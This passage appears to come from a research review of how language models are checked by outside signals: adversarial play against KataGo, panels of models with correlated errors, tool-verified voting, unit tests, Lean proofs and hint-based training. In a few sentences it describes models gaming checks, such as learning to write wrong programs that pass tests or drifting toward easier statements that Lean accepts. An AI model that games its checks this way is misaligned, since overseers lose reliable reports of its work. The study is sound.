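In May 2024, KataGo began releasing larger and stronger networks, which Tseng and colleagues did not test. Their greater strength is weak evidence that the flaw is gone, because earlier networks also became stronger and still had it. The older networks also remain in use. To judge which positions are winning, *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) uses the same May 2024 network that lost to the larger loop. The flaw probably has little effect on ordinary positions, but the network could misjudge positions with loops.

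Another possible defence is to train against a varied population of opponents instead of a single copy. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares such methods in a two-player setting other than Go. These methods produced players that were harder to exploit than one trained alone, but a newly trained opponent eventually beat each of them more than half the time.

### What carries over to language models

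The same limit applies to reinforcement learning with a checker, because an exact reward can correct only errors that appear in training. More search by KataGo resembles best-of-n with the model as its own selector. Either method can help, but both rely on the model's judgements, which may contain the error.

KataGo's own moves determine which positions it trains on, so a misjudgement can keep the relevant positions out of training altogether. By contrast, developers usually give a language model a fixed set of questions, so a question it gets wrong returns on every pass through the data, even if the model never samples the right answer. A language model that writes its own practice problems is more like KataGo, since it may rarely write problems that expose its weaknesses.

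The attacker provided an outside signal because it supplied positions that KataGo's own games rarely contained. It needed access to KataGo's network and a rule for deciding who won, but no human examples of the flaw. A program could similarly search for questions that a language model gets wrong, but it would need a reliable way to tell when an answer is wrong. Without one, the search might instead find questions on which the checker fails.

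The attackers' win rates do not indicate how often a language model will fail in ordinary use, because an attacker steers every game towards the flaw, while most users are not trying to cause mistakes. But Go is also unusually easy to defend, since it has a fixed goal, a limited set of legal moves and programs that already play far better than people. A language model accepts almost any text, so it can encounter many more kinds of rare situations than a Go program.

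## Checking one model with others

A separately trained opponent exposed a flaw that KataGo's self-play had missed. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is a second model from another developer. If it makes different mistakes, comparing their answers can reveal errors that more samples from the first model would only repeat. Published figures for how often models share wrong answers range from under 10% to nearly 90%, largely because the studies measure different things.

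### Errors that a second model repeats

Tan and colleagues looked at questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors, giving the same wrong answer in every sample. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. On the others it may have been right, wrong in a different way, or inconsistent. Any of these can reveal Qwen's error, since even a different wrong answer is a disagreement between the models.

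The 9.6% figure comes from one pair of models, tested in one direction, and Llama is five times as large as Qwen. It also leaves out questions where Llama usually, but not always, repeated Qwen's wrong answer, so a single answer from Llama would match Qwen's error somewhat more often than that.

The second model can also help without answering the question. Tan and colleagues gave it the question and the first model's answer, then trained a probe on its activations. They combined this probe's score with that of a probe on the first model:

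combined score = (1 − λ) × first model's score + λ × second model's score.

The value of λ was chosen using separate validation questions. For Llama-3.1-8B's self-consistent errors on science questions, the combination raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.87. Across four models and two sets of questions, the gain ranged from 0.015 to 0.08 when training and test questions came from the same set, and from 0.05 to 0.10 when they came from different sets.

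Part of the gain may come from using a more capable model. These are the results for detecting Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors, where its own probe scored 0.825:

| Second model | Its probe alone | Both probes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.874 | 0.879 |

The second model's size mattered more than its family here. With Qwen2.5-72B, the best setting did not use the smaller model's own probe. The small Llama model is better evidence that a difference between models helps in itself, because its probe improved the combined result despite being weaker than Qwen2.5-7B's own. The method needs access to the second model's activations, so it does not work with models available only through a company's interface.

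### Independent solvers as a selector

In *LLMs as a Jury*, Ning Liu tested a method that needs only final answers. Qwen3-235B produced 12 candidate answers to each question. DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 each solved the question once without seeing the candidates, and the program returned the candidate that most of them agreed with. Liu compared this with taking the most common candidate and with having Qwen score each candidate from 0 to 10:

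| Test | Most common candidate | Qwen's own scores | Other models' agreement | At least one candidate right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 36.7% | 30.0% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 40.0% | 43.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 33.3% | 26.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 65.4% | 62.2% | 72.6% | 79.1% |

On AIME 2024, the panel of other models picked a right answer whenever the pool contained one, which was on 17 of 30 questions. Voting got 11. On GPQA, the panel beat voting by only five of 198 questions, which could be due to chance. When DeepSeek produced the candidates, the panel beat voting by 20 points on AIME 2024 and 6.6 points on GPQA, but only matched it on AIME 2025.

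The comparison uses the same candidates throughout, but the panel may still draw on knowledge that Qwen lacks. When the four models answered the AIME 2024 questions themselves, their vote was right on 70% of questions, although Qwen's 12 candidates included a right answer on only 56.7%. A vote over 32 Qwen samples was right on 43.3%.

Liu compared panels of different models with repeated samples from one model, matching the members' average accuracy to separate the effect of using different models from the effect of using stronger ones. The panels of different models scored 12.5 to 16.7 points higher on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025 and GPQA, the difference ranged from −0.8 to +3.6 points. Independent errors therefore seem to explain much of the gain on AIME 2024, but that result comes from only 30 questions.

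A panel can also supply the pseudo-labels for training. Liu fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on its own solutions to GSM8K problems, keeping only those that matched a label. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 4.5 points when the labels came from a panel of three other models, 1.5 points when they were the model's own majority answers, and 5.5 points when they were the true answers. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were 8.5, 9.0 and 10.5 points respectively, so the panel had no advantage over the model's own majority answers. Each figure comes from a single training run.

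### The chance that every model makes the same mistake

When a panel agrees unanimously on a wrong answer, its votes give no warning. *LLMs as a Jury* derives the probability of this from a simple model. Each question has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution, and the panel's M models answer independently at that rate. A model that fails gives one common wrong answer with probability s and otherwise gives a wrong answer that no other model shares. If a is the average accuracy, ρ is the correlation between two models' errors, and k = 1/ρ − 1, then

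P(all M models give the common wrong answer) = s^M × ∏ [(1 − a)k + j] / (k + j), for j = 0 to M − 1.

The product is the chance that every model is wrong, and s^M is the chance that they all then choose the common answer.

Take three models with an accuracy of 70%, an error correlation of 0.3, and half of all errors on one common answer. Then k is 2.33 and (1 − a)k is 0.7. The chance that all three are wrong is

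(0.7/2.33) × (1.7/3.33) × (2.7/4.33) = 0.095.

Multiplying by 0.5³ gives about a 1.2% chance of a unanimous mistake. With independent errors, the chance would be 0.3³ × 0.5³, or 0.34%, so correlation makes a unanimous mistake about 3.5 times as likely.

All three models are right on 46% of questions, and when they agree, they are wrong about 2.5% of the time. This error rate depends heavily on how concentrated the errors are. If 90% of errors, rather than half, fall on the common wrong answer, unanimous mistakes rise to 7% of questions, and a unanimous answer is wrong 13% of the time.

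The formula allows only one common wrong answer. On MMLU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten options, it predicted unanimous errors on 41% of questions, but the true figure was 14%. Liu therefore measured how errors were spread over several common wrong answers, with shares s₁, s₂ and so on, and replaced s^M with the sum of the s_j^M. The prediction for MMLU-Pro became 15.5%, and predictions across seven benchmarks were off by an average of 0.9 percentage points.

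On six of the 198 GPQA questions, all four models gave the same answer and it was marked wrong. In two cases the answer was right but the grader did not recognise its format. In the other four, the models shared a convention or assumption. For example, all four models gave an energy per mole where the reference answer was per gram. Grading faults may also have lowered the GPQA scores in the first table, which are surprisingly low for such strong models.

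Correlation between pairs of models also cannot determine how often all the models fail together, as *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of the questions, and the errors of every pair have zero correlation. All three might never be wrong on the same question, or they might all be wrong on a quarter of the questions.

Chen tested 67 models on 330 MATH-500 problems, and every model failed the same 5.2% of them. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations between models predicted at most 2.3%. The gap grew with the number of models, which suggests that nearly every model gets the same few questions wrong. The 5.2% represents only 17 problems, but the rate of shared failure was also higher than predicted on a harder set of mathematics problems and on programming tasks.

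### When the vote loses to the best model

A vote among different models can still do worse than one of those models alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. The vote was right on 84.3% of them, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5%. When models answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

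Manrique and colleagues attribute the vote's result to shared errors. These clearly matter, since a majority vote of 15 models with average accuracy and independent errors would be right about 98% of the time. But the models' unequal ability matters too. The vote was nearly ten points more accurate than the average model, which was right only 75% of the time, and it beat 11 of the 15 models. It did worse than Gemini, the strongest model, partly because weaker models outvoted Gemini.

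At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Guessing could explain this, since 15 random guesses would include the right option 98.7% of the time. Some of the hardest questions were faulty or referred to a document that the models did not have.

Models from one family can outvote a better model. *Hidden Clones* (2026) combined 17 models that answer questions about images, five of them from the Qwen family. A weighted vote scored 86.7%, barely above the best model's 86.3%. On 2.5% of the questions, the best model was right but the majority was wrong, and the vote gave the wrong answer to all of them.

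Panels of judges also fail to remove errors that their members share. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. The panel matched its best member on one set of language questions and scored 6.5 and 2.5 points lower than its best member on two others. Weighting the judges by accuracy, or estimating their reliability from their votes, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and what independent judges would have achieved.

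*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) used ten judges to compare pairs of replies. The judges were five open-weight models, each with two prompts. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so their ten votes were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Treating all ten votes on each pair as separate evidence can make a chance difference between two systems look real. On one type of task, this produced a statistically significant result in 28% of comparisons where a test that counted each pair once did not.

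### Why the figures differ

Suppose two models are each wrong on 20 of 100 questions. They fail together on ten, and on six of those they give the same wrong answer. This one result supports several figures:

| What is measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Same wrong answer, among questions both get wrong | 60% |
| Same wrong answer, among the first model's errors | 30% |
| Same wrong answer, among all questions | 6% |
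| Correlation between the models' errors | 0.375 |

Tan and colleagues' 9.6% is of the second kind, and also requires both models to repeat the error consistently. The 87% from the law benchmark counts only models that failed. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, questions that few models missed also inflate it. With one failing model, the share is always 100%, and with two that guess at random, it averages 67%.

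Two models are more likely to give the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions because there are few wrong answers to choose from. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often pairs of models chose the same answer when both were wrong. The rate was 60% on one leaderboard with four-option questions, where chance would give 33%, and 42% on another, where most questions had ten options and chance would give 12.7%. As a share of the possible agreement above chance, the results are much closer, at 40% and 34%.

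Multiple choice also makes it less common for all models to fail, because some will guess correctly. Chen found no question among 130 from GPQA Diamond that all 52 models got wrong. Without the options, every model tested failed on the same ten of 79 questions (12.7%), although at least one model had answered each of those 79 correctly with options. A panel of language models graded the written answers, which adds some uncertainty to this comparison.

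Whether models make the same mistakes also depends on the subject. In *LLMs as a Jury*, the four models never agreed on a wrong answer to the 60 AIME problems, where mistakes can lead to many different numbers. In law or science, a widespread misunderstanding or a common convention can lead many models to the same answer.

### Whether stronger models err more alike

A panel of the best available models would be less useful if their remaining mistakes were more similar. Kim and colleagues studied 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another, and found that the more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched, even after accounting for whether they came from the same company. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although no public information linked the two models.

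Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the measure compares their observed agreement, c_obs, with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy, c_exp:

similarity = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

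For example, two models that are each 80% accurate on four-option questions would agree 65.3% of the time if they were independent. If they actually agree 76% of the time, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.31. The full measure uses the probabilities that models assign to each option, not just their chosen answers. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks they used.

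Stronger models may make more similar errors because they fail mainly on hard or faulty questions, where errors coincide anyway. Goel and colleagues found only slightly higher similarity on harder questions, so difficulty probably explains little of the trend. Wrong answer keys could still contribute, because models that all gave the right answer would appear to share an error. Both studies used mostly multiple-choice data.

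More recent models also make strongly correlated errors. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges. Each was right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they failed together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. That ratio is large partly because errors were rare. With the same correlation, judges that were each wrong 35% of the time would fail together only about twice as often as independent ones.

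Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overestimates the accuracy of weaker models because it marks their wrong answers as correct when it shares the mistake. In Goel and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the same questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges tested gave higher scores to models whose errors were more similar to their own, even after accounting for accuracy.

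### When a panel is worth its cost

A panel is most useful when its members are about equally accurate and make different mistakes. Chen formed every group of three from 15 models and compared each group's vote with its best member. On hard questions, the vote was on average ten points worse than the best member. But among six models of similar accuracy, three different models did 2.7 points better on average than three samples from the best one. This gain appeared in all 60 ways of dividing the samples, but it was smaller and not statistically significant on MATH-500.

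The effective number of votes is a poor guide to which panel to choose. In Hossain and colleagues' tests on one set of 400 pairs, the three strongest judges were worth only 1.4 independent votes, while a mixture of 11 strong and weak judges was worth 3.8. But by majority vote, the three were right 93.3% of the time and the 11 were right 91.5%. On a second set, where the strong judges were much less accurate, the mixture was right more often, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used judges to check product labels, a panel of 21 judge configurations was worth only 2.6 votes but outperformed every configuration used alone.

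A developer can estimate the possible benefit in advance from a few hundred questions with known answers. If the output must be one of the models' answers, no method of choosing among them can raise accuracy above that of the best model by more than

share the best model gets wrong − share all models get wrong.

On MATH-500, Chen's best model was wrong on 16.4% of problems and all 67 models were wrong on 5.2%, so choosing among the models' answers could gain at most 11.2 points over the best model. On a different mixture of questions, four programs for predicting which of 15 models to trust achieved almost none of the possible gain. If tests on labelled questions show that one model is clearly best, using it alone may be more accurate than a vote and use less compute.

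Without labelled questions, using a panel at least avoids relying on a weak model by accident, and the panel's disagreements show which answers need more checking. In *LLMs as a Jury*, four models agreed unanimously on 85% of MATH-500 problems, and those answers were right 99.5% of the time. Asking two models first, and the other two only if they disagree, gives much of this benefit with fewer calls. The average number of calls per question is then 2 plus twice the share of questions on which the first two disagree, or 2.2 on MATH-500 and 3.2 on AIME 2024. Accuracy was the same as when all four models answered every question.

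Agreement between models is weaker evidence that an answer is correct when the models share misconceptions or the question is ambiguous. When all nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* agreed, they contradicted the majority of 100 human annotators 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same accuracy. Checking only the cases where models disagree would miss all of these errors, so a developer also needs to check a sample of the unanimous answers against another source.

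## Execution, tools and proof checkers as outside signals

Several models can agree on a wrong answer because they learned from similar text. A calculator gets 408 for 17 times 24, even if every sample from every model gives 398. Running a program, testing it on examples with known results and checking a formal proof have the same advantage, because repeating an error doesn't make a checker more likely to accept it. Yang and colleagues group these signals with the outcomes of games, such as the exact result KataGo trains on.

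A tool's verdict is useful only if the tool checks the right thing. A language model often prepares the check, for instance by writing the program or translating a theorem into formal language, and it can make mistakes.

### Letting tools weight the vote

In majority-vote training, a wrong answer wins the reward if it is the most common one. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, try to prevent this by giving more votes to samples that pass a check:

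1. Sample 64 answers to a question.
2. Have a language model, the verifier, turn the reasoning in each sample into a short Python program.
3. Run the program. If its result matches the sample's answer, the sample counts as verified.
4. Give each verified sample several votes and every other sample one vote. Five votes worked best for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.
5. Use the answer with the most votes as the pseudo-label, and train on 32 of the samples as in ordinary majority-vote training.

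Suppose 30 of the 64 samples share a wrong answer, 20 are right, and the rest are scattered, so a simple majority vote would pick the wrong answer. Now suppose half of the right samples and a fifth of the 30 wrong ones pass, and each passing sample counts as five votes while each failing one counts as one. The right answer then wins with 10 × 5 + 10 = 60 votes, against 6 × 5 + 24 = 54 for the common wrong one.

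This does not correct the result on Question B, where about 54 samples would share the wrong answer and six would be right. Even with a perfect verifier, the right answer would get only 30 votes against 54. A larger weight would be enough if the verifier were perfect. At the pass rates above, however, about 11 wrong samples and three right ones would pass, so the wrong answer would win at any weight.

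Those pass rates are close to the real ones. The verifier judged samples from three different models and was correct 73% to 75% of the time. Rejecting every sample would have been correct more often, because at most about a fifth of the samples were right. Only 25% to 39% of the samples that passed were right. These figures, together with the share of right samples that passed, imply that right samples passed slightly more than twice as often as wrong ones.

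Liao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500 with both kinds of vote. These are its accuracies by difficulty:

| MATH-500 level | Before training | Plain vote | Tool-verified vote | Gain from tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 25.9% | 95.0% | 95.2% | 0.2 points |
| 2 | 33.0% | 88.0% | 88.2% | 0.2 points |
| 3 | 36.3% | 85.0% | 87.3% | 2.3 points |
| 4 | 32.5% | 69.7% | 72.0% | 2.3 points |
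| 5 (hardest) | 22.3% | 47.0% | 49.0% | 2.0 points |

Liao and colleagues emphasise that the relative gain grows with difficulty, from 0.2% to 4.3%, but the gain in percentage points stops growing at level 3. On AIME 2024, accuracy rose from 15.8% with plain voting to 20.8% with tools, a difference of one or two questions out of 30.

The tool-verified vote did better than plain voting in all 15 combinations of five models and three tests, so the overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. But many of the individual differences are smaller than the variation between runs, and some of the plain voting results came from the original TTRL paper instead of new runs.

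### How much running the code contributes

The method adds both a second model and a Python interpreter. To separate their effects, Liao and colleagues also had the verifier judge samples without running any code. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AIME 2024, this raised accuracy from 15.8% to 18.3%, half of the gain achieved when the verifier also ran code.

When the model being trained acted as its own verifier and ran code, its accuracy reached only 16.7%. Two larger models gained almost as much from verifying their own samples as from using the separate verifier, so a second model is not always necessary.

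A program can catch an arithmetic error but miss a mistake in how the problem was set up. If a sample uses the wrong formula and the verifier copies that formula into the program, the program will confirm the wrong answer. When many samples share the mistake, many of them may pass the check.

The logic puzzle Knights and Knaves, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, allows a more direct check. Suppose A says that B is a knave, and B says that A and B are of different kinds. If A is a knave and B is a knight, then A's statement is false and B's is true, as the rules require. The verifier translated the puzzle into logical constraints, which a program called Z3 checked. A small Qwen model's accuracy fell from 52.1% to 48.6% with plain majority-vote training, but rose to 78.5% with this check. The gain was probably so large because the constraints represent the puzzle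 itself, not the model's reasoning about it.

Tools also help without further training. On AIME 2024, a plain vote over 16 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was right 19.2% of the time. A tool-verified vote was right 20.8% of the time, the same as a single sample after tool-verified training. On MATH-500, the trained model scored 74.6%, compared with 65.5% for the tool-verified vote without training.

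These experiments do not show whether tools prevent the collapse that majority-vote training can cause on large problem sets. Liao and colleagues trained on the test sets, which have at most 500 questions, and training is more stable on small sets with or without tools.

### Puzzles that are easy to check

He and colleagues looked for this collapse in a different task, Countdown puzzles, which ask for an arithmetic expression that reaches a target from given numbers. With the numbers 3, 5 and 9 and the target 24, for example, 3 × 5 + 9 is a solution. Finding a solution can take many attempts, but checking an expression takes a single calculation.

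He and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 4,000 puzzles. To set the reward, they asked the model whether each of its own expressions was correct. These judgements became less accurate around step 200 but then recovered, and the share of correct expressions rose throughout. Both models did better on new puzzles than when they were rewarded for confident answers.

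The model itself was the checker in this experiment, although He and colleagues use the result to argue for external rewards. The result is therefore evidence that training can work when a model judges answers more easily than it produces them. It does not test rewards from running a program. He and colleagues did have a short program that could evaluate the expressions, and they used it to measure accuracy and to train another model for comparison.

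The model's own checks were also sensitive to wording. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model improved with only one of two checking prompts. The instruction-tuned version improved with both, from just over 60% to more than 80%. A program that calculates the expression would avoid this problem using almost no compute.

### Wrong programs that pass the tests

For most programming tasks, no short calculation can settle whether an answer is right, so developers use tests, which run the program on a limited number of inputs. A wrong program that passes every test is a false positive. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) points out that false positives weaken the main attraction of repeated sampling, the ability to keep generating programs until one is correct. With imperfect tests, the first program that passes may still be wrong.

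Suppose a model writes a right program with probability p, right programs always pass, and wrong ones pass with probability f. The chance that a passing program is right is

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

| One sample is right | Passing program is right, if 5% of wrong programs pass | Passing program is right, if 0.5% of wrong programs pass |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 93% | 99% |
| 10% | 69% | 96% |
| 1% | 17% | 67% |
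| 0.1% | 2% | 17% |

Drawing more samples makes it more likely that some program passes, but not that the first one to pass is right. If one sample in a thousand is right (p = 0.001) and 5% of wrong programs pass (f = 0.05), 100 samples will almost certainly include a passing program, but the first one to pass will be wrong 98% of the time. A passing program is more likely to be wrong than right whenever p is smaller than (1 − p)f, the share of all samples that are wrong but pass.

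The same tests are therefore less trustworthy on harder problems and with weaker models. Brown and colleagues' model fixed 56% of software faults within 250 attempts, but if tests decide what counts as a fix, that figure includes any wrong fixes that passed.

The formula assumes that each wrong program has the same chance of passing, but programs that share an error can all pass the same tests. For example, a function meant to return the largest number in a list might start with zero and replace it whenever a larger number appears. This common mistake gives the wrong result if every number is negative, but every program that makes it will pass if the tests contain only positive numbers. On Question B, if the common wrong answer were such a program, 85 of every 95 passing programs would be wrong. Rerunning the same tests would not catch them, but adding one test with a list of only negative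 numbers would catch all 85.

False positives affect training too. In a group of 16 programs, suppose two are right and one of the 14 wrong ones also passes. All three get the same advantage, +2.08, so training makes the wrong program more likely along with the right ones. If all 14 wrong programs pass, every reward is equal and the model learns nothing from the group.

He et al. argue that external checkers remain equally reliable as a model improves. This is true of a checker's verdict on any particular program, but training changes which programs the model writes. If the model learns to write a kind of wrong program that always passes, the share of false positives can grow even though the tests stay the same.

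### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

A proof checker checks every step of an argument, so it does not depend on a limited set of test cases. Lean, the best known, is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write both theorems and proofs. If Lean accepts a proof, the proof is valid for the statement written in the code, except in rare cases caused by bugs in Lean itself, of which there has been at least one.

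The statement in the code may still differ from the one a mathematician had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a mistranslation of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem is that a^n + b^n never equals c^n when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is a whole number of 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a version stated for all natural numbers a, b and c is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

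That mistake would show up when someone tried to prove the statement, since no valid proof exists. Mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove are more dangerous. If the translation required a, b and c to be both positive and less than 1, no whole numbers would qualify, so the statement would be trivially true and Lean would accept a very short proof.

Comparing statements can take a lot of work. Xena describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry when the post appeared, that relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's standard mathematics library. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to Xena, the best evidence that these definitions are right is that Axiom's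 system proved the theorem. This makes sense because the theorem claims that its list is complete, so a faulty definition of one group would probably leave a gap and make the theorem false.

Even when the formal statement is right, the written proof may not match the formal one. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up, and finds that they do not correspond. This mismatch does not invalidate the Lean proof, but it means that Lean's acceptance does not show that the written argument is correct, because an AI system can change or repair an argument while translating it.

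Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, a problem that no algorithm can solve in every case. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not show how often a translation of an ordinary paper goes wrong.

Repeated attempts can make mistranslation more likely. If a model is allowed to change the statement and retry until Lean accepts a proof, this favours versions that are easy to prove, much as repeated sampling finds programs that pass incomplete tests. Taking the most common of several translations would not help if the model misreads the theorem the same way each time. Keeping an approved statement fixed while the model searches for a proof avoids this problem.

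### Training on translated problems

Mistranslation is less harmful when the aim is to train a model. He and colleagues cite AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind trained on millions of problems translated automatically into formal language. In this kind of training, the model attempts proofs, the proof checker accepts or rejects them, and reinforcement learning makes accepted proofs more likely.

A proof of a mistranslated theorem is still a valid proof, so the reward is correct and the model can learn from it. In majority-vote training, by contrast, a wrong pseudo-label rewards an incorrect answer. The main drawback of a mistranslation is that the model may spend time on trivial or uninteresting problems. The mistranslation becomes serious when someone takes the proof as an answer to the original question.

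### The October 2026 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions or partial progress on 372 mathematics problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that an internal model produced the results and that the company published Lean code with the papers. According to Xena, about 45% of the papers have some Lean code. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% have a complete Lean proof.

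A complete Lean proof can still cover less than a paper's main result. Xena examined 290 theorems with Lean code and found about 38 for which the code did not state the main theorem. One paper sets out a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper, so the code does not confirm the full proof. OpenAI had not presented this code as a proof of the full conjecture. For many of the other papers, people had not yet compared the formal and written statements when Xena wrote in November, though Xena saw no reason to expect mismatches.

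OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. According to Xena, none of the three had Lean code. OpenAI had warned in its notes, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection of the results, that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

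Lean would have rejected an invalid step if someone had formalised it, but the withdrawals are weak evidence about how much Lean reduced errors across the release. If 55% of the papers had no Lean code and errors were equally common in both groups, three independent withdrawals would all come from papers without code 17% of the time. But a single mistake caused all three, so the chance is closer to 55%. Leech and colleagues also count 14 papers that needed repairs, but do not say how many of them had Lean code.

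A formal proof can settle the central question without covering everything in the accompanying papers, as a more recent result shows. In December 2026, OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. They describe spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly, which the conjecture rules out. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), Lean accepted the proof for one such space, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. That proof does not cover the papers' broader results, including that there are infinitely many of these spaces.

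### Problems with nothing to accept

A proof checker can reward a proof only after the model has found one. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems, so the 372 with results are about 9% of the total. On the rest, as on Question C, the model produced no correct proof for even a perfect checker to accept.

When a model can't prove a general theorem, it may still prove it for one dimension or one class of objects, and the checker can accept that proof and training can reward it. Leech and colleagues report that, by OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. Whether rewarding a special case helps the model prove the general theorem depends on whether the two proofs share steps.

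## Hints, worked solutions and new material for unsolved problems

If a model never finds a correct answer, a checker has nothing to reward. Developers can overcome this by giving the model something it would rarely or never write by itself, such as the first steps of a solution, another model's full solution, an error message or a document. The help is normally available only during training, so it is useful only if the model later does better without it.

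### Starting from part of a solution

Suppose a solution needs five steps, and a model gets each one right 5% of the time when the earlier ones are right. It writes a correct solution with probability 0.05^5, or about three times in ten million. If a developer supplies the first three steps as a hint, only two remain, and the model succeeds one time in 400. The hint raises the share of 16-sample groups that contain a right answer from about one in 200,000 to about one in 25.

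Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, use this effect in a method called privileged on-policy exploration:

1. Take a person's written solution to a hard problem and cut it at several evenly spaced points.
2. Give the model each opening, and keep the shortest one from which it reaches the right answer at least once. If none works, use a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution.
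3. Put the problem into the training set twice, once alone and once with the opening and an instruction to study it and continue.
4. Run reinforcement learning with a checker on what the model writes.

The human text appears only in the prompt, and training never rewards the model for reproducing it. Qu and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, using problems that the model had failed in all of 128 samples. They also measured accuracy on two competitions outside the training data, AIME 2025 and the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT):

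| Training | Hard problems, one sample | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, one sample | HMMT 2025, one sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, no openings | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with openings | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% | 37.8% |
| Fine-tuning on full human solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 33.9% | 24.5% |
| Fine-tuning on openings and the model's own correct endings | 5.1% | 24.5% | 38.1% | 30.1% |

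The first row shows that the model could still solve some of these problems occasionally, so ordinary reinforcement learning had correct solutions to reward. That training accounts for 25 of the 35 points gained in pass@16, and the openings added the other ten.

The model had trained on the hard problems, so it may have memorised some answers. The HMMT result is better evidence of a general improvement, because the model had not trained on those problems and still gained almost seven points more with openings than without them.

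### Solving the problem without the hint

In the five-step example, suppose training with the opening raises the success rate of the last two steps to 80% each. Without the opening, the model must still produce the first three steps, so it solves the problem with probability 0.05³ × 0.8², or one time in 12,500. This is 256 times as often as before, but if attempts are sampled in groups of 16, only about one group in 780 would contain a right answer.

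A developer could then shorten the opening from three steps to two. The model would succeed 3.2% of the time, and 41% of groups would contain a right answer. Once the model has improved at the third step, the developer can remove another step, and so on until the model starts from the question alone.

Qu and colleagues kept each opening the same length throughout, and the gains still carried over. They attribute this to the way reasoning models write. A model given three steps often restates them, checks them or goes back to try another route, so it practises from points close to the start of the problem, some of which it could reach without help.

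To test this, they told the model to continue without repeating or paraphrasing the opening. It then solved more of the problems with the opening and fewer without it, as their explanation predicts. The solutions it wrote without help also had less in common with the human ones.

Other methods try to directly limit dependence on hints. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a hint only when every sample in a group has failed, so hints become rarer as the model improves. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a second model to write hints in response to the first model's current mistakes. The second model receives less reward for a hint if the first model would be unlikely to produce the resulting correct solutions without it.

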